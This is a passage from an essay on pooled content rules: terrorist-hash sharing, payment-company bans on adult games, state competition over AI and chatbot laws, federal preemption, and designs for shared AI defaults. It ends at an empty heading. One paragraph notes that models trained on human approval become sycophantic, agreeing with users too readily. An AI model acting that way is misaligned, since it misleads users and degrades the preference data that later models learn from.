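Social media companies have shared their judgements about terrorist content. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a common database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later became an independent organisation. When one member adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can detect copies without having to find and review the video themselves.

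A single company can therefore add a video to GIFCT's database, and each member decides under its own rules whether to remove the video from its own platform. But a small platform with few moderators might delete every match automatically. One company's decision would then act as a ban on that platform too, much as one server's block can spread through Fediverse blocklists. The platform's users and the communities it hosts can't opt out, although the platform itself can.

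Pooling can bring large benefits when speed matters. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. People kept editing the video to avoid detection, so Facebook shared the hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies. A small platform could hardly have found so many versions alone, and victims' families gain little if a video disappears from one site but stays on another.

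The legal scholar Evelyn Douek accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, but in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) she warns that they can do so without enough oversight. She uses "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which companies work together to remove material or users, while outsiders can't see how they decide. Someone who disagrees with one platform's rules can normally try another, but switching doesn't help if the platforms share a mistake. Cooperation can also extend the largest companies' standards to smaller ones and make a contested decision look like a consensus.

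Douek's objection is weaker for child sexual abuse images, which the law defines fairly clearly and almost every community would ban. It is stronger for terrorism, which has no agreed definition and where the purpose of a video matters. The same footage of an execution may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, but both copies have the same hash. GIFCT initially relied heavily on a United Nations sanctions list, which concentrates on Islamist groups. In 2021 it widened its categories to include material such as attackers' manifestos, which reduced that bias but gave members more difficult judgements to share.

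Douek proposes opening these arrangements to independent scrutiny and giving people a way to challenge mistakes, rather than forbidding cooperation. Court decisions and changes in technology ended COPA and the Production Code, but neither has ended GIFCT's database. Corrections depend mostly on members disputing individual entries, and a user whose video disappears may not know the database was involved.

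### Payment companies and adult games

Payment companies can impose a common rule without running a platform. An online shop usually needs a payment processor, a bank and a card network to take a customer's money, and the sale fails if any of them refuses. Their combined rules therefore work like an any-ban rule.

In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter urging payment companies to stop serving platforms that sold games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Steam, the largest store for PC games, then prohibited content that might violate the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games. Itch.io, which is popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them.

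The campaign's letter concerned games about sexual violence and abuse, but Itch.io also hid lawful games about ordinary adult relationships. Itch.io said it had to act quickly to keep its payment services. A platform that could lose its income over a few products has good reason to remove everything that looks similar, even if its customers and most of the payment companies would accept those other products.

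Pressure from payment companies can also stop serious harm. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard cut off payments to Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Pornhub then removed most of its videos because it had not verified who uploaded them. Mastercard later required banks to make sure adult sites checked the age and consent of the people shown. People filmed without their consent had struggled to get the videos taken down one site at a time, and a rule enforced through payments could protect them on many sites at once.

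That rule addressed identifiable harm to real people, whereas the rule that affected Steam was much vaguer. Mastercard forbids transactions that are illegal or that it decides, in its sole discretion, may damage its goodwill. In August 2025, Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand when they rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games.

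Developers therefore had no obvious place to appeal, and players who wanted the games could not opt out of the rules while using the same cards. Steam kept its new rule after Mastercard's statement. Itch.io began listing free adult games again at the end of July, because people could download them without a payment company.

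## Regulatory races to the bottom, the top and the middle

Film studios and payment companies mostly took communities' rules as given and looked for one standard that would satisfy enough of them. But rule-makers also respond to one another. A state's legislators might loosen its AI rules because they fear that developers will move to a neighboring state, or tighten them because a larger state has shown that developers can cope with stricter rules. The rules can then move away from what residents want before anybody pools them.

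In a regulatory race, rule-makers change their standards in response to one another's to attract or keep firms or users. Rules can also become alike without a race. Suppose California requires chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software, and a year later everyone in Nevada gets the same reminders. If Nevada's legislators passed the rule to win business from California, this is a race. If they copied California's text to avoid drafting their own, it is imitation, and if the two legislatures agreed on a common rule, it is deliberate harmonisation. Nevada may also have passed no rule, and its residents get the reminders because companies found it easier to follow California's rule everywhere.

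The phrase "race to the bottom" is ambiguous too. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, distinguishes competition that makes rules laxer from competition that makes them worse. His clearest example is American company law. The legal scholars William Cary and Ralph Winter agreed that states competing for company registrations had loosened their rules. Cary thought managers gained at shareholders' expense, while Winter thought competition would improve the law because investors would punish companies that registered under bad laws. Stricter rules can also be worse, as when every neighbourhood blocks a facility the region needs.

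### Two states in a race to the bottom

Swire describes the traditional argument with two identical states that each regulate pollution at a strictness of 7 on a ten-point scale, the level that suits their residents best. Some illustrative payoffs show how both could end up at 4. Suppose clean air is worth 6 points to a state's residents at level 7 and 3 points at level 4. The two states also share a fixed number of factories, whose wages and taxes are worth 10 points in total. Each state gets 5 points if their rules are equally strict. Otherwise, the laxer state gets 9 and the stricter one gets 1.

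| | State Two stays at 7 | State Two drops to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **State One stays at 7** | 11 points each | State One 7, State Two 12 |
| **State One drops to 4** | State One 12, State Two 7 | 8 points each |

Each state gains a point by dropping to 4, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop, and both get 8 points instead of 11, with dirtier air and the same number of factories. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A federal minimum of 7 would solve it, and both states should welcome one. Supporters of federal child labour laws made a similar argument, because northern states feared losing their factories to the South, where employers could still hire children.

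The dilemma depends on how readily factories move. A state that drops to 4 loses 3 points of clean air, so it comes out ahead only if it attracts more than 3 points' worth of factories. If it attracted just 2 points' worth, it would end up with 10 points instead of 11, and neither state would start the race.

### Revesz's objection and Swire's reply

The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that this traditional account had no sound theoretical basis. He accepted that competition would generally make environmental rules less strict, but he expected the result to be efficient. He relied on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for investment by choosing a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. In the model, more investment raises wages, and states cut the tax to zero, then loosen the pollution limit only as long as residents value the extra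 wages more than the cleaner air they give up.

For example, suppose a new factory would raise local wages by $10 million. The state should accept it if residents would pay $8 million to avoid its pollution, but refuse it if they would pay $12 million, even if a neighbouring state would take it. The dilemma disappears because the last factory a state attracts benefits residents no more than its pollution harms them, so losing it leaves them no worse off and they have no reason to compete for it. In the two-state game, by contrast, a state that stays strict loses factories worth 4 points and gets nothing in return.

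Swire thinks Revesz moved from one model to the other without explaining why the two-state problem would vanish among many states. In Oates and Schwab's model, no state bases its decisions on what other states do, so a strategic race can't occur. Swire's main objection, though, is to three other assumptions.

In the model, officials know exactly how many factories a looser rule will attract, how much wages and pollution will rise, and how residents weigh one against the other. Pollution never crosses a state border, and officials always do what residents want. In reality, a few companies that each face large costs have far more reason to lobby than millions of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air, so rules can end up laxer than residents want even if no factory moves.

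All three assumptions seem even less realistic for AI. Officials can't easily estimate how many serious accidents a rule on testing AI models would prevent. A model developed in one state can harm people in all the others, and a handful of developers have a great deal at stake in any rule. Competition over AI rules is therefore unlikely to be efficient in the way Revesz described. But this doesn't mean a race is under way. Nor would a federal law obviously solve the problem of lobbying, since companies lobby Congress too. Swire did not compare the two levels of government in detail.

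### The California and Brussels effects

Competition can also make rules stricter, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect. Companies that want to sell in a large market have to meet its standards, and once they have paid to do so, they have less reason to oppose the same standards at home. Companies inside the strict market may even favour tough rules, because they can often comply more easily than outside rivals. Once products that meet the standard are on sale, it is harder to argue elsewhere that compliance is impossible.

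Vogel's main example is car exhaust. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990, Congress tightened the national limits to California's level and let California set even stricter ones. Four years later, twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced they would follow California's newer standards.

Swire points out that this works for products but not for the processes that make them. California can require cleaner exhaust from every car sold there, but it has little control over smoke from a factory in Nevada. The effect is also weaker if people can shop across a border, which makes it harder for a small state like Delaware to set a standard that others follow.

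A rule about what a chatbot tells its users is a product rule, so a state can apply it to any company that serves people there. A rule about how a developer secures its models or treats its laboratory staff is closer to a process rule, and states other than the developer's own may find it hard to enforce. Users can also get around a state's AI product rules by disguising their location online, which is easier than buying a car in another state.

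In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how companies can end up following European Union rules worldwide, even in countries that haven't adopted them. She gives five conditions for this. The EU's market has to be too valuable for companies to leave, and the EU has to be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules also have to cover something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Companies also have to find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

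The last condition matters most for AI. Suppose one American state requires frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human, and a separate version for that state would cost a company $1 million a year. If showing the reminders in the other 49 states would lose the company $200,000 of business a year, it should use one version everywhere, and the strict state's rule becomes the national default. If the reminders would lose it $20 million, it should build the separate version.

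Developers can change many AI settings for a single jurisdiction with little work, but if a rule concerns something the model learned in training, they might have to train and test a second model. They can therefore end up applying some of a law's requirements everywhere and others only where the law is in force.

The EU has softened parts of its AI Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images. Because the high-risk duties were postponed, it is too early to judge whether companies will apply them outside Europe.

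### The race to the middle

The theories so far predict that states will try to outdo one another. According to Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, states often have more reason to fit in. He identifies four benefits of adopting a law that many other states already have:

- **Information:** Legislators can see how the law has worked elsewhere.
- **Familiarity:** Companies already know what the law requires, which makes the state more attractive to them.
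- **Interoperability:** Rules that fit together make it easier to operate across state lines.
- **Less risk of federal intervention:** Congress has less reason to override a law that is already common.

The "middle" in this theory is wherever most states are, which may be far from what most people want. Suppose six of the first ten states to regulate chatbots choose a strictness of 2, and the other four choose 7. The average is 4, but legislators in the eleventh state gain the most from choosing 2, even if their residents would prefer 5. Their choice then makes 2 even more attractive to the twelfth. This resembles anchoring, except that the legislators knowingly accept the trade-off for practical reasons.

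Magnuson finds the race to the middle partly reassuring, because it counteracts races to the bottom and the top and reduces the number of conflicting laws. But a mediocre rule that many states have adopted can crowd out a better one that few have tried. States also experiment less, and people who dislike the common rule have fewer places to go.

The threat of federal intervention was unusually strong for AI in 2026, but it did not make every state cautious. By May, the federal government had threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". That month, a trade group for technology companies asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it could fragment regulation. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

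### How common are regulatory races?

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on four fields in which people often expect races: labour law, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to write their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both conditions are met only in rare circumstances.

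Much more often, political pressures inside each state or country produced a variety of rules. This resembled what economists call Tiebout sorting, in which people and firms settle in places whose policies suit them. When rules did converge, it was more often because governments deliberately harmonised them or copied one another.

The survey gives good reason to doubt that similar AI laws result from a race unless there is specific evidence of one. A race is especially unlikely to explain chatbot laws, because companies can't escape them by moving. A developer that leaves Washington still has to follow the state's chatbot law when it serves people there. It could threaten to withdraw its product from the state, but it would lose those customers if it did. A race is more plausible for rules that apply where developers build data centres or train models, since they can do that work elsewhere.

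Showing that a race was under way would require evidence that developers had moved, or credibly planned to, because of a rule, and that legislators had changed the rule in response. Legislators who warn that AI companies will leave may believe it, but they may also be repeating a lobbyist's claim.

We can learn much less from the survey about competition among AI developers, because a factory may take years to relocate while a chatbot's users can switch in a minute. Two developers could therefore be in the same position as the two states in the game, each preferring that both refuse risky requests but loosening its own rules for fear of losing users. This race could happen even if laws became stricter.

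State legislatures were proposing rules on chatbots in 2026 rather than removing them. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

### Twelve laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The twelve laws have a lot in common, but individual states go further on particular points.

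| Subject | What the laws have in common | A state that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All 12 require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI | Washington: providers must stop chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human |
| Suicide and self-harm | All 12 require a system for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help | Oregon: continued signs of risk require more intervention, based on clinical best practice |
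| Under-18s | Ten, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections such as blocking sexual content | Connecticut: providers may not offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions |
| Users' ages | Most apply these protections if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor | Colorado: providers must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
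| Professional claims | Several forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals | Colorado: the restriction also covers other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers |

The laws also cover different products. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition that can include any software that simulates human conversation. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or narrow functions, such as video game characters.

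These exceptions can be hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out that a customer service chatbot may also answer general questions and chat about other things. Many bills don't specify whether an exception depends on the chatbot's main purpose.

A company that wanted one product for the whole country could follow the strictest state rule on each subject, combining Washington's rule on disclosure with Oregon's on suicide, Connecticut's on minors and Colorado's on age and professional claims. No state has enacted this combination, and 38 states had no companion-chatbot law. The company would be pooling the states' rules itself, applying an any-ban rule to each setting separately.

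It is unclear whether AI companies will do this. They may vary their products by state, or follow some strict rules everywhere and others only where they must. The relative costs suggest the latter. Telling every user that a chatbot is software costs little, so a company might as well do it nationwide. But if it withdrew a companion chatbot from minors nationwide, it could lose customers in every state, so it has a strong reason to make that change only in Connecticut.

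If companies behave this way, the national default will contain the rules that are cheapest for them to follow, which aren't necessarily the ones that the most states want or that prevent the most harm. Researchers could check in 2027 by opening identical accounts in Connecticut, Washington and a state without a companion-chatbot law, then comparing what each account allows. They would also need to find out why the accounts match or differ, because a company may add a safeguard everywhere after a lawsuit or public scandal.

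### Bills copied from a template

Some of the similarities among these laws come from copying. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. But the new bills differed from Oregon's law in ways that could benefit AI companies. Five of the six, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots built into another service, and critics thought this might let Meta and Google avoid the rules. The bills also limited when victims could sue, and the most restrictive ones left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.

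Another change concerned when companies had to apply the rules for children. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. A safety advocate called provisions like this a loophole, because a company could suspect that a user was a child and still do nothing. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, worried instead that the rules could push companies to verify everyone's age or collect too much data about how people behave.

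Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests some kind of coordination, but it doesn't prove that Google drafted them. Google and the bills' sponsors didn't respond to Transformer's questions about Google's role. A Chamber of Progress official said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted when discussing individual provisions with legislators.

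All of this can happen without a race between states. Legislators may copy a bill because it is ready to use, and a company can promote the same wording in six states without threatening to leave any of them. This pattern fits Swire's concern about lobbying better than it fits the two-state game.

Advocacy groups write templates too, as companies do. In January 2026, Winters, Williams and Bouffard published *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law for three consumer, privacy and children's groups. They used language from existing laws and bills where they could. The bill would treat chatbots as products, set liability standards and let state attorneys general write safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it.

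Legislatures can also change a template before they pass it. Of the six states Transformer described, all but Arizona now have companion-chatbot laws. Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or narrow functions. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of access to sexual features justifies it. These requirements suggest that companies did not simply write the laws they wanted.

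Still, copying makes it risky to treat each state's law as a separate judgement. If the laws in those five states all descend from Oregon's, the twelve laws have only seven independent starting points. Counting all twelve as independent evidence that a provision works would be the same mistake as counting copied entries in a shared blocklist separately. But each legislature debated and voted on its own bill, so the copies show at least that legislators found the text acceptable.

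The ACLU (2026) used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025, and showed how such comparisons can trace the reach of model legislation. Researchers could use the same method to measure how much of the template survived in the five states' final laws, but not to determine why legislators had copied it.

### Should federal rules be a floor or a ceiling?

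Congress could replace some of this variety with a national standard. The effect would depend on whether the standard was a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. Suppose five states regulate AI at strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and Congress sets a standard of 4.

| Federal law | Strictness in the five states |
|---|---|
| Floor at 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 |
| Ceiling at 4, with no floor | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 |
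| Floor and ceiling at 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal standard | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The technology industry has mainly wanted Congress to prevent states from setting their own rules, which lawyers call preemption. An early attempt, similar to the last row of the table, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. An attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also stalled that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

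President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and included the threat to withhold broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two Democratic senators responded with a bill to repeal the order (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*).

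Opinion did not divide neatly by party. Semafor quotes Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, who wanted a national floor but thought states should be free to go further. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* cites a lawyer who said a draft by Marsha Blackburn, another Republican senator, would broadly preserve "generally applicable" state laws.

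In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

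Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal law a minimum, so state laws that protect people more would remain in force.

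The industry's strongest argument for a ceiling is the cost of following many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also concerns government revenue, so it doesn't count any harm that state laws would have prevented.

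The downside of varied state rules depends largely on whether companies can cheaply adapt their products to each state. If they can, a federal floor lets Connecticut protect its children without changing what people in Texas can use, and the case for a ceiling is weak. If they can't, a floor might allow the strictest state to set the rule for everyone, as Supreme Court justices feared would happen with obscenity on the web. A ceiling would prevent this, but it would also stop states from trying stricter rules that others might later want to copy, a point Swire made about California's car standards.

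A federal minimum can be justified even without a race to the bottom. Legislators in the 38 states without a companion-chatbot law may simply not have addressed the subject yet, and a federal minimum would protect people there too. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't do much for them, because it mainly concerns how the largest developers manage and report risks.

The revised bill will face a House with a Democratic majority in January 2027. Trahan had not released its full text by 29 November, and its effect will depend largely on how it defines a more protective state law. Suppose a state requires more frequent audits than the federal law but gives developers longer to report incidents. If courts compare one requirement at a time, the state could keep its audit rule but lose its reporting deadline, leaving developers with a combination of rules that neither legislature wrote. If courts compare the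 laws as a whole, they will have to decide whether the more frequent audits make up for the longer reporting deadline.

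## Designs that keep a shared default open to change

Congress can change a national AI law only by passing another one, which may take years. A platform has more freedom with a shared default because it can decide in advance whose choices count, how long the default lasts and how easily a community can choose something else.

### Counting only the choices communities made themselves

A count of every community's current setting includes many communities that merely kept the default. Suppose 100 forums have a setting for AI images and the default is a ban. Twenty forums chose the ban, 30 chose to allow AI images, and 50 never opened the settings page. The count would be 70 to 30 for the ban, although the forums that made a choice favoured allowing AI images by 30 to 20.

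The platform could record where each setting came from, such as a moderator's decision, a copied template or the default, and count only the moderators' decisions. Anchoring would then no longer be mistaken for support, and copied entries in a shared blocklist would no longer strengthen the case for a block.

However, this count leaves out communities that kept the default because they like it. If 35 of the 50 silent forums would have chosen the ban, forums actually favor the ban 55 to 45, and counting only active choices gives the wrong answer. A better method is to ask a random sample of forums what they would choose, without showing them the default. On a large platform, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

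Even these answers may reflect earlier defaults. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes a similar loop in AI training. Models learn from human approval to agree with users too readily, and the resulting conversations supply preference data for the next models. A developer could weaken this loop by asking some people to write down their own views before seeing the model's answer.

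Counting communities equally also rewards them for splitting. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, dividing one perspective into two can double its influence without changing anyone's opinion. Moderators could do this by opening a second forum with the same members. The platform could count both forums as one, but it would have to decide how many members two forums must share before it combines them.

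### Expiry dates and equal thresholds

If rules expire, nobody has to campaign to reopen them. For example, a ban on AI images that forums adopted during a wave of spam would end after a year unless they renewed it. Expiry dates make it much less likely that rules will only get stricter over time.

But expiry favours whatever setting applies when a rule lapses. If only bans expire, inattentive communities tend to become more permissive, and the reverse happens if only permissions expire. It would be fairer to ask every community the same question on the expiry date, whichever setting is in force, and keep the old setting until they have answered.

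Voting thresholds can favour one side too. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that a law that is hard to repeal should generally be just as hard to pass, because requiring a supermajority improves the law's quality, which compensates for the risk of being stuck with it. For a default, this might mean that 60% of communities must agree to adopt a ban and 60% to lift it. The ban would then survive until its support fell to 40%. If it instead needed 60% support at every renewal, it would end at the first renewal where support was below 60%, which favours permission. A simple majority favours neither side, but the default could flip whenever support moved between 49% and 51%.

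Frequent changes are a burden because everyone has to adapt each time. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* explains that supporters of a change gain its benefit minus the burden of adapting, while opponents bear both the loss and that burden. Suppose a change gives each supporter 10 points a year, takes 10 points a year from each opponent, and takes 4 points once from everyone for adapting. If it lasts one year, each supporter gains 6 points and each opponent loses 14, so it does more good than harm only if over 70% of communities support it. If it lasts five years, each supporter gains 46 and each opponent loses 54, so it breaks even at 54% support.

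A platform could therefore change a default whenever at least 55% of communities want it stricter or at least 55% want it looser. This small margin makes the default more stable but somewhat less responsive. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, communities need both stability and responsiveness, because people can't plan around rules that keep changing, but fixed rules can't deal with new behaviour.

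### Replacing the voters

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system in which the voters expire instead of the rules. The aim is to stop AI from holding a society to the values it had when developers trained the model. The system has three stages:

1. The developer asks many people to compare responses and finds a few dimensions that explain their disagreements. A short list of weights on those dimensions then predicts how each person would rank other responses.
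2. When a user asks a question, the AI writes several possible responses. A jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one the user sees.
3. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer estimates their weights and adds them to the pool of jurors, but keeps the old dimensions, which avoids most of the cost of retraining.

Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who placed different weights on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Juries of 30 voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases.

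When jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that depend on first choices usually picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule usually picked the 20th-century jury's. The mixed jury's usual winner was never one the 21st-century jury usually chose. Freedman set each century's values by hand, so the test illustrates how old jurors can outvote new ones but isn't evidence about real history.

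To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes a sliding window that includes only people recruited in the last *ω* periods. If the population's values shift by at most *δ* per period, using older jurors adds at most (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2 to the error. With a window of five periods, this limit is 2*δ*. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, so chance has more effect on the jury's makeup.

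New jurors may still have absorbed values from the AI's earlier answers, and a sliding window can't correct for that. Because the dimensions stay fixed, the system could also miss a new concern that didn't divide people when the developer first collected data.

### Publishing the spread of settings

A platform could keep an unpopular rule from looking popular by showing, beside the default, what share of communities independently chose each setting. A new moderator might see, for example, that 52% of forums chose to ban AI images, 38% chose to allow them with a label, and 10% chose to allow them all.

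The platform should include rare settings, because a summary can look accurate and still omit them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only 10% of the group, but it omits the answer those people chose.

Moderators would also want to see what communities like theirs chose, but the platform can divide the results only so finely. If it sorts 1,000 communities by five types, four sizes and ten countries, the groups average only five communities each. Groups that small are unreliable for comparison and may reveal individual communities' choices. Publishing the spread can also encourage people to follow the majority, so the platform might show it only after a community has made a provisional choice.

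### Showing views, matching them or following them

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI system can respond to disagreement, and later work has widely adopted this distinction. For example, a user might ask whether a 12-year-old should have a phone.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
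| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that somebody has specified | It may produce a stereotype of that perspective |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | It repeats harmful views if they are common |

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor rule for how an assistant should behave. If 60% of schools let a homework assistant give full answers, an assistant that gives them 60% of the time would suit none of them. Local settings need steerable pluralism, because each school wants the assistant to follow the school's choice consistently.

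A model can change its answers in response to a setting and still misrepresent the community. Suppose 60% of a forum's members support a proposal. A model estimates 50% without information about the forum, and 90% when told which forum to represent. The estimate has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 10 points to 30. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore recommends comparing steered answers with evidence from the people they are meant to represent.

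### Separate defaults for different contexts

If communities have different needs, an average of their norms may not suit any of them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared language models' advice with the norms of online advice communities. In clear cases of harm, the communities gave people permission to act, while the models did not. A default based on average internet norms could therefore suit a support forum poorly.

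*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to form groups without fixing their number in advance. Each participant states their values and how far they are willing to compromise. The method links participants whose positions are close enough for both to accept. Linked participants gradually move towards each other, while their original values pull them back. Links form or break as positions change, and each connected group ends up with its own agreement.

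The researchers applied this to 876 people's views on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The narrowest tolerance produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and wider tolerances produced eight, three and one. The researchers preferred eight groups, which fitted people nearly as well as 45. Having the municipality supply sustainable energy to the whole country came first in one of the eight groups and last in another. With data from 36 countries in the European Values Study, the method produced 11 groups, two groups or one, depending on the tolerance.

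The method can move communities further than they agreed to go, because it compares their current positions instead of their original ones. Suppose five communities want strictness levels of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each tolerates a gap of 2.5. At first, each is linked only to its nearest neighbours. As they move closer, more links form and all five can end up at 5, 4 points from where the two outer communities started. A platform could prevent this by checking the final agreement against each community's original setting.

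Context-specific defaults also require the platform to know which context applies. Asking a language model to guess a community's preferences is risky. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. The best model picked the community's preferred response about 40% of the time, from an average of four options, and accuracy was lower for small communities. Developers have since released much stronger models, but a platform can avoid guessing by asking moderators what their community is for.

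### Checking whether communities have any influence

Communities also need a way to find out whether their choices affect the AI. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating the whole system as a voting rule. The system receives a question and each stakeholder's stated preferences, and its answer counts as the election result. Researchers can then test the system for properties they would want in any election.

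One such property is participation, which means that nobody should get a worse result by stating a preference. To measure it, a tester could run the system with and without one school's preferences and count how often the answer without them suits the school better. Testers could also compare answers that use everyone's preferences with answers that ignore them, since something has gone wrong if everyone prefers the second kind.

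Fairness over time also matters. Bachmann and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that helps pupils find university courses. The chatbot may reasonably leave out a university when answering one question, but repeatedly leaving it out when it offers relevant courses suggests a bias.

They also think the public should influence decisions before and during development, including whether to use AI at all. Stakeholders could set conditions for releasing a system, using a median for numerical thresholds. They could also decide separately about each new use, so a school that accepts an AI tutor would still have to decide whether to accept an AI that grades exams. These repeated decisions would take a lot of time. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who should count as a stakeholder in each case, and they did not test their proposals on a real system.

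### A common floor and easy overrides

To stop dangerous uses from spreading, a platform can enforce a narrow set of minimum rules against severe harms and let communities decide everything else for themselves. The law already sets some of these rules.

Anthropic gives its Claude models a few absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behaviour. Most of the other guidance in its January 2026 constitution describes what Claude should consider when using its own judgement. Anthropic says fixed rules can be more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. That risk is a good reason to keep a floor of fixed rules short, and to review it when an unexpected case shows that a rule does more harm than good.

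Above the floor, communities should be able to override the default easily. The setting should be visible when a community joins, take one step to change, and survive software updates. This helps with unwanted defaults that last only because they are hard to change. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a more thorough override, in which small models representing particular communities connect to a general model. Developers can add a community model without retraining the general model, but someone still has to build and maintain it.

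Easy overrides won't help people who never look at their settings. They work best alongside a reasonable default and an occasional request to review it.

### The case for uniform rules

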